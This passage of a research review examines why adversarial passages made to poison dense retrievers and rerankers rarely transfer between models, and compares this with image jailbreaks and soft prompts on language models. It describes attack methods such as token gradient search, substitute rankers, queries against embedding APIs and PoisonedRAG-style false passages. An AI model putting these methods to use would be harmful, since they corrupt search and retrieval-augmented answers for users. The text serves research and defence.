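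The retrievers in these tests are small by current standards, at roughly 110 million parameters each. Many of the best retrievers are now large language models trained further to produce embeddings. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six of these, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, and two smaller retrievers, BGE-M3 and the MS MARCO version of Contriever. They used the faster version of the older search to make 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

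The table gives top-20 success rates in percent for 50 passages on the retriever used to make them.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
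| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever-ms is the only one of the eight retrievers in this study that uses a dot product. The others use cosine similarity, so the attacker gains nothing from an embedding with a large norm. Larger models may also be more resistant. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

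Li and colleagues then tested each set of 50 passages directly on the other seven retrievers. The transfer rate was below 1% for all 56 pairs on all three datasets. Even Contriever-ms, which a direct attack fools on 89% to 99% of queries, hardly ever ranked passages made for the other retrievers in its first 20 results.

As in the earlier matrix, some of these failures are stronger evidence against transfer than others. In 7 of the 24 combinations of retriever and dataset, the passages succeeded less than 1% of the time even on their own retriever, so they were very unlikely to work on other retrievers. Those combinations account for 49 of the 168 transfer results, including 21 from GTE, for which the search never produced a working passage. The failure of passages from Contriever-ms is much stronger evidence. So is the failure of passages from BGE-M3 and Linq on HotpotQA, which had worked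 on about half of the queries on their own retrievers without any help from embedding length.

Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed come from the same family of language models, but passages made for ReasonEmbed succeeded on 24.1% of HotpotQA queries with ReasonEmbed and on less than 1% with Qwen3. Among language models, adversarial examples had often transferred better between models with a common origin, such as Vicuna and Guanaco.

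A better search might still succeed against the large retrievers, despite the low rates. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GASLITE on three newer models, two of them built on language models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the query was known, the adversarial passage reached the top ten results every time. That task is much easier than covering a whole dataset with 50 passages, and GTE was not among the three models, but the result suggests that the weak white-box results are partly due to limits of the older search. A search that worked on all eight retrievers would also give a fairer test of transfer between them.

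### Strings that outscore relevant passages

The passages above each targeted a group of queries and counted as successes only if they ranked in the top 20 results. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, made the task easier by optimising one string for each query, and reported the strings' ranks as well as their successes. The search uses no gradients. It starts with 256 characters of filler, mostly colons, and tries 50,000 single-character changes. It keeps a change only if it raises the retriever's similarity score for the query, and it rejects any string that contains a word of three or more letters from the query.

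Gupta compared each finished string with the relevant passage that the same retriever scored highest. Seven datasets and five retrievers gave 35 settings, with 256 queries in each. The strings had the higher average score in 32 settings, and the three exceptions were all on ArguAna. In those 32 settings, the string outscored the passage on 67% to 99% of queries, depending on the setting. The strings' median rank in the full collection was first in 28 settings.

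Random strings of the same length won at most 0.4% of the time on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, so text does not score highly just because it is strange. The optimised strings contained almost no dictionary words, which makes their scores hard to explain by relevance as a reader would judge it.

Gupta also tried each string made for E5, BGE-base or Contriever on the other two of these three retrievers. The table shows the percentage of queries on which the string outscored the victim's best relevant passage.

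| Source and victim | SciFact | SciDocs | FiQA | ArguAna | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same retriever (range) | 85.2–98.4 | 86.7–96.9 | 79.7–89.8 | 44.1–98.8 | 92.6–98.8 |
| E5 to BGE-base | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 22.3 |
| E5 to Contriever | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| BGE-base to E5 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| BGE-base to Contriever | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Contriever to E5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 35.2 |
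| Contriever to BGE-base | 6.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 19.9 |

All of these sources except BGE-base on ArguAna were strong, so the low transfer rates are informative. Outside NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, transfer never exceeded 15.6% and was often close to zero. A rate of 0.4% is one query out of 256.

NFCorpus may be an exception partly because the best relevant passage was easier to outscore. For all three retrievers, that passage had a lower average score on NFCorpus than on any other dataset. On Contriever, strings from BGE-base outscored it 11.3% of the time, although their average rank was 1,721 out of about 3,600 passages.

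The ranks on SciFact show some transfer that the success rates don't. The table gives a string's average rank among the collection's 5,183 passages, where a lower number is closer to the top.

| Victim | Random string | Made on E5 | Made on BGE-base | Made on Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 1,482 | – | 179 | 60 |
| BGE-base | 2,820 | 190 | – | 278 |
| Contriever | 3,497 | 1,207 | 1,862 | – |

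For every pair of retrievers, a string optimised on one ranked well above a random string on the other. On E5, strings optimised on Contriever rose from around 1,500th place to 60th on average, which would still fail a top-20 test. The optimisation partly transferred, but rarely enough for a string to outrank a relevant passage.

This comparison leaves open whether the search found features that two retrievers associate with the particular query or made the strings look more like ordinary text in general, which would raise their rank for any query. A string optimised for a different query would be the right control, but Gupta does not report one. Each transfer figure also comes from a single run.

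E5 was the retriever most vulnerable to transferred strings on every dataset, but random strings also ranked higher on it than on the other retrievers. GoogLeNet showed the same pattern among the image classifiers.

Gupta's strings transferred poorly even though the search that produced them uses no gradients. This counts against an explanation that Li and colleagues suspected in their 2025 study, that passages fail on other retrievers because the search depends so heavily on the source's gradients. A common architecture does not seem to be enough for transfer either. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, E5 and Contriever are both 12-layer BERT models of the same size that average their token vectors to form an embedding. Yet the strings Gupta made on E5 beat Contriever's best relevant passage on only 0% to 5.1% of queries outside NFCorpus.

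## Why passages optimised on one retriever fail on another

The studies of transfer between retrievers measured how often adversarial passages fail, but did not test why. Other results can still narrow down the causes, because several proposed explanations also apply to image attacks or jailbreak suffixes that did transfer. The degree of failure also matters, since a success rate of 0.0% can cover anything from near misses to complete failures.

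### What a success rate of zero can hide

In their 2025 transfer test, Li and colleagues inserted up to 50 adversarial passages into a collection of 2,681,468. If an inserted passage were ranked at random for every question, its chance of being in the top 20 would be 20 in 2,681,468, or about 0.00075%. With 50 such passages, the chance that at least one is in the top 20 would be about 0.04%, or 1.3 of the 3,452 test questions on average. A table with one decimal place would show this as 0.0% more often than not, so a reported zero is what we would expect if the optimisation had no effect on the second retriever.

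A passage can also count as a complete failure even if optimising it had a large effect. For example, a passage that rose from the middle of the ranking to place 10,000 for every question would still count as a complete failure, despite overtaking more than 1.3 million others.

The zeros do limit how far the passages could have risen in the rankings. A passage's rank usually varies from question to question, so a general rise should carry it into the top 20 for some of them. If the ranks of all 50 passages were spread evenly over the first 10,000 places, each passage would have a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the top 20 for a given question. Nearly 10% of questions, or more than 300, would then have at least one of these passages in their top 20. Li and colleagues saw nothing close to that, so any rise must have been much smaller or have stopped short of the top 20 for almost every question.

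Even on the retriever under attack, the success rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted how often 100 GASLITE passages reached the top 10 and the top 100 for unseen MS MARCO queries on any subject. The table gives the percentage of queries for five of their nine retrievers.

| Retriever | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 12.9 | 57.4 |
| E5 | 9.5 | 56.0 |
| mMPNet | 5.7 | 28.5 |
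| GTR-T5 | 3.4 | 27.3 |
| MiniLM | 0.9 | 7.7 |

Without the optimised tokens, the attacker's messages reached the top 100 for at most 0.05% of queries on any of the nine retrievers. Measuring only the top 10 would have missed most of the optimisation's effect.

A better transfer test would report each passage's rank on the victim retriever and compare it with the ranks of two controls. The first control is the same tokens in random order. If the optimised passage ranks higher than this shuffled version, the victim's ranking depends on more than the choice of words. The second is a passage optimised for unrelated queries, which would show whether the gain is specific to the subject. The *NONSENSE* strings rose in rank on other retrievers, which suggests that partial gains exist, but that study lacked the second control.

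Similarity scores would reveal even smaller effects. The useful measure is the gap between the adversarial passage's score and the 20th result's, divided by the standard deviation of all passages' scores for that query. This makes retrievers with different score scales comparable.

### Discrete text and different vocabularies

Adversarial passages are made of discrete tokens, but that alone cannot explain why some fail to transfer. Jailbreak suffixes are also made of discrete tokens, and one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Some optimised passages transfer too. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), passages optimised on a surrogate retriever had an average hit rate of 64.7% in the first ten results of five other retrievers, though relevance may account for part of this success because the attack tries to preserve the meaning of ordinary text.

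Li and colleagues speculate that differences between the retrievers' token embeddings contribute to the failure. The retrievers might split a passage into different tokens or represent the same tokens with different vectors.

Differences in how retrievers split text into tokens explain little of this failure. Six of the seven retrievers tested use the vocabulary of BERT, an earlier Google language model. The exception is ANCE, which is based on RoBERTa. In 30 of the 42 pairs of source and victim, both retrievers therefore split any text into exactly the same tokens, and transfer was just as poor among those pairs.

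Differences in token vectors are harder to rule out as a cause, because each retriever learns its own. But language models also learn their own, and some adversarial suffixes still transfer between them. Contriever-ms started its further training from Contriever's token vectors, so their vectors are probably still similar, yet Zhong and colleagues found almost no transfer between the two models.

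An attack with the opposite aim provides more direct evidence. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added ten optimised tokens to relevant documents to stop retrievers from finding them. They optimised one version of the tokens using the final-layer vectors of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model and another using only its token embeddings, then tested both on a retriever built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. This retriever returned 35.8% of the relevant documents in its first 25 results before the attack, 34.2% with the final-layer version and 28.5% with the token-embedding version.

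On two retrievers from other model families, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point. If differences between token embeddings were the main barrier to transfer, the version that relies entirely on those embeddings should have done worse. The result counts against the token-embedding explanation but doesn't disprove it. Hiding a document may be easier than promoting one, because the attacker only has to move it away from the relevant queries.

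### One source retriever and many queries

Zhong and colleagues' search can score up to 500,000 candidate versions of each passage, but it scores them all on a single retriever, so its objective doesn't reward a passage for scoring well on others. Similarly, targeted images transferred far better when Liu and colleagues optimised them on four classifiers together instead of one. Targeted images are a fairer comparison than untargeted ones because an adversarial passage has to reach the top for particular queries, not merely confuse the retriever.

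This makes optimising on a single retriever a plausible cause of the failure, but neither Zhong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this by optimising a passage on several. An attacker could do so fairly simply by adding up the token gradients, because the retrievers share BERT's vocabulary. The scores would need rescaling first, since ordinary passages have an average embedding length of about 1.7 in Contriever and 66 in Dragon+, and Dragon+ would probably dominate a plain sum of dot products.

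Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their GASLITE passages on retrievers other than the source and found that transfer was limited but did occur within families. Passages transferred between Contriever and Contriever-ms, between E5 and Arctic (which its developers trained from E5), and between aMPNet and mMPNet, which share a pretrained model. aMPNet uses cosine similarity and mMPNet a dot product, so a different scoring rule does not always prevent transfer. The number of queries targeted also seems to matter, since transfer was weaker when the attacker targeted queries on any subject than when the attacker knew the query or its topic.

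The transfer between Contriever and Contriever-ms contrasts with Zhong and colleagues' result for the same two models. GASLITE's stronger search may explain part of the difference. The easier goal may explain more, because a passage for a large group of queries scores lower on each of them than a passage aimed at one query would. A small loss on the second retriever is then enough to push the broader passage out of the top results. The *NONSENSE* strings, each optimised for a single query, also transferred more often than passages for broad groups, though that study counted success differently.

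### Weaknesses that belong to one retriever

Passages optimised on Contriever rely on embeddings with unusually large norms, and another encoder may not give the same text such a large norm. It would be easy to measure the norms these passages get from the other encoders, but neither transfer study reports them.

Retrievers that use cosine similarity differ in their weaknesses. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the average cosine similarity between short toxic statements and unrelated search queries was 0.685 in E5 and 0.016 in MiniLM. E5 places almost all text in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. An attacker's passage therefore starts out fairly close to every query, and one passage can cover a wide range of them. With one passage per topic, the GASLITE attack placed a passage in the top ten results for 42.6% of unseen queries on E5 and 12.4% on MiniLM. Ben-Tov and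 Sharif present the link between anisotropy and vulnerability as a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

E5's text embeddings point in a narrow range of directions, and a passage that benefits from this loses that benefit on MiniLM, whose embeddings are more spread out. Embedding length cannot explain every failure, because the passages made for BGE-M3 and Linq, which do not rely on it, also failed on other retrievers.

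### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Image attacks on language models have also failed to transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a connector converts these into vectors that a language model can process along with the text. The researchers used gradient descent on the pixels of a single image to make the model answer any accompanying harmful request helpfully. This avoided the difficulties of optimising discrete text.

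Researchers optimised images to attack 30 vision-language models one at a time. Each image worked within 500 steps on the model it was optimised on, but never on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images on three sets of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its set, after about as many steps as a single model had needed, but on no model outside the set. Using several source models had greatly improved the transfer of targeted images between classifiers, but it did not improve transfer here.

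The researchers then looked for pairs of models similar enough for transfer to succeed. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The table gives approximate scores in percent.

| Model receiving the image | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The source model | – | 87.5 |
| A model with the same starting weights and some additional training data | 15 | 40–60 |
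| The source model after three passes through its training data instead of one | 30 | 40 |

Even further training on the same data was enough to remove most of the effect. This resembles the poor transfer from Contriever to Contriever-ms.

One pair of similar models showed no transfer. Both started from the same weights, but the source's connector and language model were trained together, while the victim's connector was first trained alone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspect that the way the connector passes image information to the language model is critical. When they optimised the attack on eight models very similar to the victim, it reached nearly the maximum score, except on the model with two-stage training. Adding source models helps only if they share the relevant weaknesses with the victim.

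The researchers also suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. They estimate that there are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes but around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size they used. With so many images to choose from, the optimiser can find one that works on eight models at once but fails on a ninth.

This idea does not fit retrieval well. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so there are about 10²²⁴ possible passages of 50 tokens. That is far closer to the figure for suffixes than to the figure for images, yet the passages transferred less well than many suffixes. The idea also does not fit adversarial images for ordinary classifiers, which often transfer even though a photograph has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible altered versions when each pixel value can change by at most 16.

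The number of tokens an attacker can optimise may still affect transfer within one kind of attack. Zhong and colleagues found that passages of 20, 50 and 100 tokens had similar success rates against Contriever-ms (79% to 82%), while 10-token passages succeeded 63.5% of the time. They did not report whether the shorter passages transferred better, which would be simple to test.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

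Two of the same researchers, working with three others, proposed a more general explanation a year later. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations do not unless the two models' representations are aligned. They start with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum:

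f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network multiplies the representation by Q⁻¹, where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation itself. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. The two are equal for every δ only if Q leaves the weights w unchanged. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the attack has an even chance of moving the second output in the wrong direction. For the most effective δ of a given length, the average size of the second change, as a fraction of the first, is about

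√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, a common size for language models, this comes to 1.2%. The chance that the fraction exceeds 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

The mathematics is sound, but the result for inputs follows directly from assuming that the networks compute the same function, which separately trained networks do not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the argument must depend on the experiments.

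#### Classifiers and language models

One experiment used ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting values. Each attack optimised a single change to make 20 images of one class be classified as another chosen class, using one to seven of the classifiers as sources. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the sources. Changes to the networks' internal representations were just as effective on the sources but mostly failed on the other classifiers, with occasional success only at the earliest layer tested. The size limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. Changes that large would be very visible if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the high transfer rate for pixel changes may be partly due to their size.

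The researchers used soft prompts to attack language models. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, here 80, that the attacker optimises freely and places before the embeddings of the request. The vectors need not match real tokens, so no one could type them as text. The researchers tested eight models in three groups, because a soft prompt fits only models with embeddings of the same length. A soft prompt rarely made any model answer more harmfully except the one it was optimised on. However, the optimisation was unstable, and some soft prompts were weak even on that model. The transfer rates the researchers cited for comparison, from Zou and colleagues' suffixes, came from different models.

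Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models, often with as much success as on the source model. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of three datasets and saving it every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 versions including the original. Any two versions' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

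Centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that *AnchorRep* also used, separated fine-tuned versions from independent models less well. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models. This measure compares how texts are arranged relative to one another, so rotating all of one model's vectors together does not change it. Soft prompts, however, need the models' axes to match as well as their arrangement of texts. A high value with a low cosine is close to the situation in the theory, where two models arrange texts alike but along different axes.

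#### Text and images on the same models

The researchers then optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from a set of 16 and tested them on the other 14, with no image in the input. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix, and tended to be higher when the tested model shared a language model with the source. Image jailbreaks had failed on models from the same collection, but the success of some text suffixes shows that those models are not resistant to transfer in general.

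Gupta and colleagues conclude that images act on these models more like changes to internal representations than like ordinary inputs. They found that different models' connectors produced dissimilar vectors for the same picture. When they skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. These results fit the suspicion that connectors block the transfer of image jailbreaks.

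Treating an image as a representation is awkward, though, because the victim receives the same pixels that the attacker changed. If the networks compute the same function, the theory predicts perfect transfer for any change to the input, whether text or image. A further difficulty is that pictures Zhang and colleagues optimised on CLIP models often changed how commercial vision-language models described them. Gupta and colleagues note that other successful image attacks had narrower aims, such as producing one particular answer, whereas theirs had to override the model's refusals for any request. They do not know which of these differences determines whether an image transfers.

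### Does the distinction explain retrieval?

Neither group tested retrievers, so applying the argument to retrieval is an inference. Adversarial passages seem to combine both kinds of attack. The attacker submits text, which is an input, but chooses text whose embedding scores highly against the source retriever's average query embedding q̄. That embedding is a direction in one model's representation space, and another retriever arranges its space differently.

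In the mathematics, however, a passage is clearly an attack on the input. The source retriever gives an adversarial passage a the score q̄ · E_p(a), which has the same form as w · φ(x), with q̄ in place of w. If a second retriever had the same embeddings turned by a rotation R, both the query and the passage would turn together:

(R q̄) · (R E_p(a)) = q̄ · E_p(a)

Different axes alone would not stop a passage from transferring between retrievers. Suppose the source retriever embeds a query as (1, 0) and an adversarial passage as (0.9, 0.1), for a dot-product score of 0.9. If the second retriever rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0.9), and the score is still 0.9.

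Differences between retrievers' embedding axes would matter only if an attacker could insert a vector directly. Real attackers insert text, and the second retriever computes its own embedding for it. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well inserting vectors would work, using the average embedding of each group of queries in place of a passage. On E5, 100 such vectors would reach the top ten for 47.1% of unseen queries on any subject, compared with 9.5% for their actual text passages. Copying those vectors into an unrelated retriever should fail for the reason Gupta and colleagues give.

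The failure must therefore come from a disagreement about the text itself, with the second encoder placing the passage farther from the queries than the source does. The two encoders are likely to agree on ordinary passages because their training rewards high scores for passages that answer a question. Training does much less to make them agree on strings of unrelated tokens. An attacker who searches through hundreds of thousands of such strings will tend to select those that the source scores unusually high, and a second retriever may not make the same errors. This explanation fits the results better than a difference in axes and also accounts for the role of embedding length, but no one has tested it directly.

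To test whether the disagreement between two retrievers is specific to optimised text, one could choose a pair whose embeddings have the same number of dimensions, find the rotation that best maps one retriever's embeddings of ordinary passages onto the other's, and apply it to the embeddings of adversarial passages. If the ordinary passages matched well and the adversarial ones did not, the disagreement would be specific to optimised text. If neither matched, the retrievers would differ more generally.

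Researchers could also study the problem by training Contriever further on MS MARCO, saving it at regular intervals, and testing the original adversarial passages on each version. This would show how much the model can change before the passages stop working. The Llama versions in the soft-prompt experiment remained vulnerable through 800 steps, with cosines above 0.9, but none of the studies reports the equivalent cosine between Contriever and Contriever-ms.

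## Retrieval attacks designed for black-box victims

Most of the passages that failed to transfer came from attacks on a single retriever, so the failures may be due more to that method than to retrieval itself. Attacks designed for black-box victims are a better test of transfer, although several of them succeed by other means.

### Imitating a search engine's rankings

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast method, such as a dense retriever, picks a few hundred candidate passages, and a slower model called a reranker puts them in their final order. Unlike a dense retriever, a reranker usually processes the query and the passage together and outputs a single score.

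An attacker who sees only the order of the results can train a substitute on that order, much as Papernot and colleagues trained one on a classifier's labels. *PRADA*, a 2022 attack on rerankers (unrelated to the 2018 study of substitutes with the same name), did this against a BERT model trained to rank web documents and passages from MS MARCO. For each query, the substitute learned to score the victim's top result above the other 99 results. The attack then used the substitute's gradient to find influential words in a document and choose a synonym for each. It submitted each change to the victim and kept it only if the document rose in the ranking.

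The researchers attacked texts ranked between 11th and 100th, and counted a rise of even one place as a success. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 96.7% of documents and 91.4% of passages. The attacker checked every change on the victim, so these are not transfer rates. The table shows success rates, in percent, for versions of the attack with parts removed, which better indicate what the substitute contributed.

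| How the attack chose replacement words | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute's gradient, checked on the victim | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Random direction, checked on the victim | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| Substitute's gradient, unchecked | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| Random direction, unchecked | 5.8 | 10.6 |

With checking, the direction of the gradient hardly mattered. The attack could try up to 50 replacements per document, and if each had an independent 10% chance of helping, at least one would help more than 99% of the time. Without checking, the gradient raised success on documents from 5.8% to 39.6%, which is evidence of transfer. The unchecked versions also dropped the restriction to synonyms, so the table measures the effect of checking less precisely.

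Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, finished each text on the substitute before trying it on the victim, so their results measure transfer directly. They collected the victim's rankings for 6,980 queries and formed about 400 pairs of passages from each. They then trained a BERT model to give the higher-ranked passage of each pair the higher score. In simplified form, the loss for a pair with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, where the victim ranked passage i higher, is

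−log( 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)) )

The loss is small when sᵢ is well above sⱼ. For one victim, a reranker built on MiniLM, an average of 77.0% of the top ten results were also in the substitute's top ten. Two BERT rankers that differed only in their random starting values shared 75.3%, so the substitute matched the victim about as closely as two training runs of the same model match each other.

Liu and colleagues then optimised six words to place in front of an irrelevant passage, adding loss terms that favoured fluent wording and a natural link to the passage. For each of 100 queries, they attacked the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages. The table shows the percentage of attacked passages that reached the victim's top 50.

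| Source of the added words | MiniLM victim | BERT-Large victim |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on this victim's rankings | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Substitute trained on the other victim's rankings | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| Similar model trained only on relevance labels | 2.4 | – |
| The query itself, with no substitute | 81.8 | 83.8 |

Against MiniLM, words made on a substitute trained to imitate its rankings succeeded about four times as often as words made on a similar model that had never seen those rankings. Against BERT-Large, success hardly depended on which victim the substitute had imitated. The words made on MiniLM's substitute lifted 15.6% of passages into that substitute's own top 50, and about two thirds of that success carried over to MiniLM. This is far higher than the near-zero transfer between dense retrievers, but the task was also easier because the attacker knew each query and wrote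 for that query alone.

If any rise in rank counted as success, the attack's success rate would be much higher, at 92.2% of passages for MiniLM. HotFlip, run on the same substitute, raised 75.2% of them, but by an average of only 12 places, and none reached the top 50. A passage ranked near the bottom of 1,000 has almost no room to fall, so a small rise is weak evidence that an attack works.

Both studies attacked rerankers, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked dense retrievers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*. They used contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related items close together and unrelated ones far apart.

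### Tokens made for unseen retrievers

An imitation attack still needs the victim to answer thousands of queries. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li and colleagues tried to attack a retriever without any access to it or knowledge of what users would ask. Their attack hides a relevant document by adding ten tokens to it, rather than promoting an irrelevant one. They based it on the observation that retrievers give texts on the same topic similar embeddings.

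Let T be a set of texts on one topic and X′ a text on some other subject. A retriever f separates X′ from the topic by a gap ε if

sim(f(Xᵢ), f(Xⱼ)) ≥ sim(f(Xₖ), f(X′)) + ε for all Xᵢ, Xⱼ and Xₖ in T

Every pair of texts within the topic must therefore be more similar than any pair that includes the outsider. Let p be the share of outside texts for which this holds. Li and colleagues estimated p with ten generated documents on each of 24 topics. With a retriever built on Qwen1.5-7B and a gap of 0.1, p was 96.1% for Gothic architecture but zero for American politics.

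Their theorem concerns a surrogate g, a victim f and an altered document d′. It starts from the condition that the attack has pushed the document out of its topic on the surrogate:

max over X in T of sim(g(d′), g(X)) ≤ min over Xᵢ, Xⱼ in T of sim(g(Xᵢ), g(Xⱼ)) − ε_g, with ε_g > 0

For example, if the least similar pair of biology texts has a similarity of 0.55 on the surrogate, the altered document's similarity to every biology text must be below 0.55. It then follows from the theorem that, with probability p for the victim, the document's similarity to a query on the topic will also fall below the victim's own range for that topic. Transfer should therefore be most likely when both retrievers separate topics well.

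The theorem assumes much of what an account of transfer has to explain. To get from the surrogate to the victim, the proof treats a document that the surrogate places outside the topic as really being about something else. Yet the document keeps all its original words, and the ten added tokens may exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate. The proof also relies on a probability p that describes ordinary texts on other subjects, but an optimised text is not a random draw from those.

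Li and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the claim. They took the documents whose similarity to the query had not risen on the surrogate and checked whether it had fallen on the victim. Depending on the dataset, similarity on the victim had also not risen in 58.9% to 80.0% of cases, but it had fallen by at least 0.05 in only 0.9% to 7.6%. The check has no control using ten random tokens, which might also lower a document's similarity to a query.

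To make the tokens, Li and colleagues had a language model write several queries that the document might answer. The search then alternated between changing the ten tokens to move the document away from the closest query and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. The tokens therefore had to work against queries that kept changing, but the search used only one source model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5.

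The researchers altered every relevant document in four collections of about 50,000 to 62,000 documents each, and tested seven retrievers. The table covers six of them and gives the average percentage of relevant documents in the first 50 results, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column shows results for GCG, run on the same source model with knowledge of the true query.

| Victim | No attack | Tokens designed for transfer | GCG with the true query |
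|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3 | 32.9 | 32.7 |

The largest drop was on Qwen1.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as the source. The drops on the other retrievers ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. With about 100 queries per collection, a difference of a point or less may be due to chance.

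Two of the older attacks had an advantage in the comparison. GCG had the true query, and *PRADA* had both the query and access to the victim, but neither lowered the figure for Qwen1.5-7B by even 2 points. The comparison is unfair to *PRADA* and a third attack, PoisonedRAG, however, because both were built to promote documents, not hide them. PoisonedRAG raised the figure for Qwen1.5-7B to 49.4% instead of lowering it. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model asked for text to hide a document tends to write about the document's subject anyway.

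Li and colleagues also ran plain GCG on the generated queries, without the true one, which gave both attackers the same information. Averaged over the four collections, the full method lowered the figure by 6.7 points more than plain GCG did on Qwen1.5-7B, 1.2 more on Jina and 1.0 more on EmbeddingGemma. Designing for transfer therefore helped a lot on Qwen1.5-7B, which is in the source model's family, but only slightly on the other two models.

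Promoting a document, which corpus poisoning requires, remained difficult. In a small test, Li and colleagues reversed the loss and tried to make one randomly chosen document appear for every economics query. Its rate of appearance in the first 50 results rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. They used a single source model, so they did not test whether optimising on several retrievers would work better.

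### Text that any retriever finds relevant

PoisonedRAG gets much higher success rates without optimising anything on a retriever. It attacks retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using retrieved passages. The black-box version plants fluent passages that contain the question and support a false answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions from Natural Questions in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. With a retriever but no reranker, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 88.2% of the targeted questions.

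This attack uses no source model, so its success does not depend on a shared weakness that transfers from one model to another. A retriever learns to give high scores to passages that discuss the question, and a false passage can discuss it as directly as a true one. A better retriever should therefore find such a passage more reliably. The vulnerability comes from trusting whatever the collection contains, so it would remain even if the encoder had no adversarial examples.

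The rerankers in *Order-Disorder* behaved similarly. Inserting the query lifted more than 80% of irrelevant passages into the top 50. Any claim of transfer based on readable text therefore needs a control that inserts equally relevant but unoptimised text. Without it, a high success rate on several retrievers may show only that they all rank text on the right subject highly.

### Optimising on the victim itself

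An attacker can also avoid relying on transfer by scoring candidate texts on the victim. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif did this with two embedding models, the open E5 and OpenAI's proprietary text-embedding-3-small. For each model, they used 61 search queries about Harry Potter to optimise ten passages, which they inserted among 8 million others. They then tested 62 new queries, and at least one adversarial passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of them. With only 62 queries, the difference between 72% and 76% is two or three queries.

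Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked E5 with GASLITE, which needs gradients. OpenAI's model doesn't give customers gradients, but it returns the embedding of any text they submit, which is enough to compute a candidate's loss exactly. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore attacked this model with a random search that changes a short run of tokens, gets the new embeddings and keeps a change that lowers the loss.

This attack is black-box because the attacker never sees the model's parameters, but it requires the embedding vectors. Most search engines hide these and show only a ranking, but an embedding service returns the whole vector. A company that builds its search on a commercial embedding model may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own system private, because an attacker can buy access to the same model and use it to prepare passages.

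### Defending a retriever and estimating its risk

Even if every adversarial passage built with one source model fails, the retriever may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Contriever-ms resisted passages optimized against other retrievers but was vulnerable to passages optimized against it directly. The MiniLM reranker looked much safer until attackers imitated its rankings or inserted the query into the passage.

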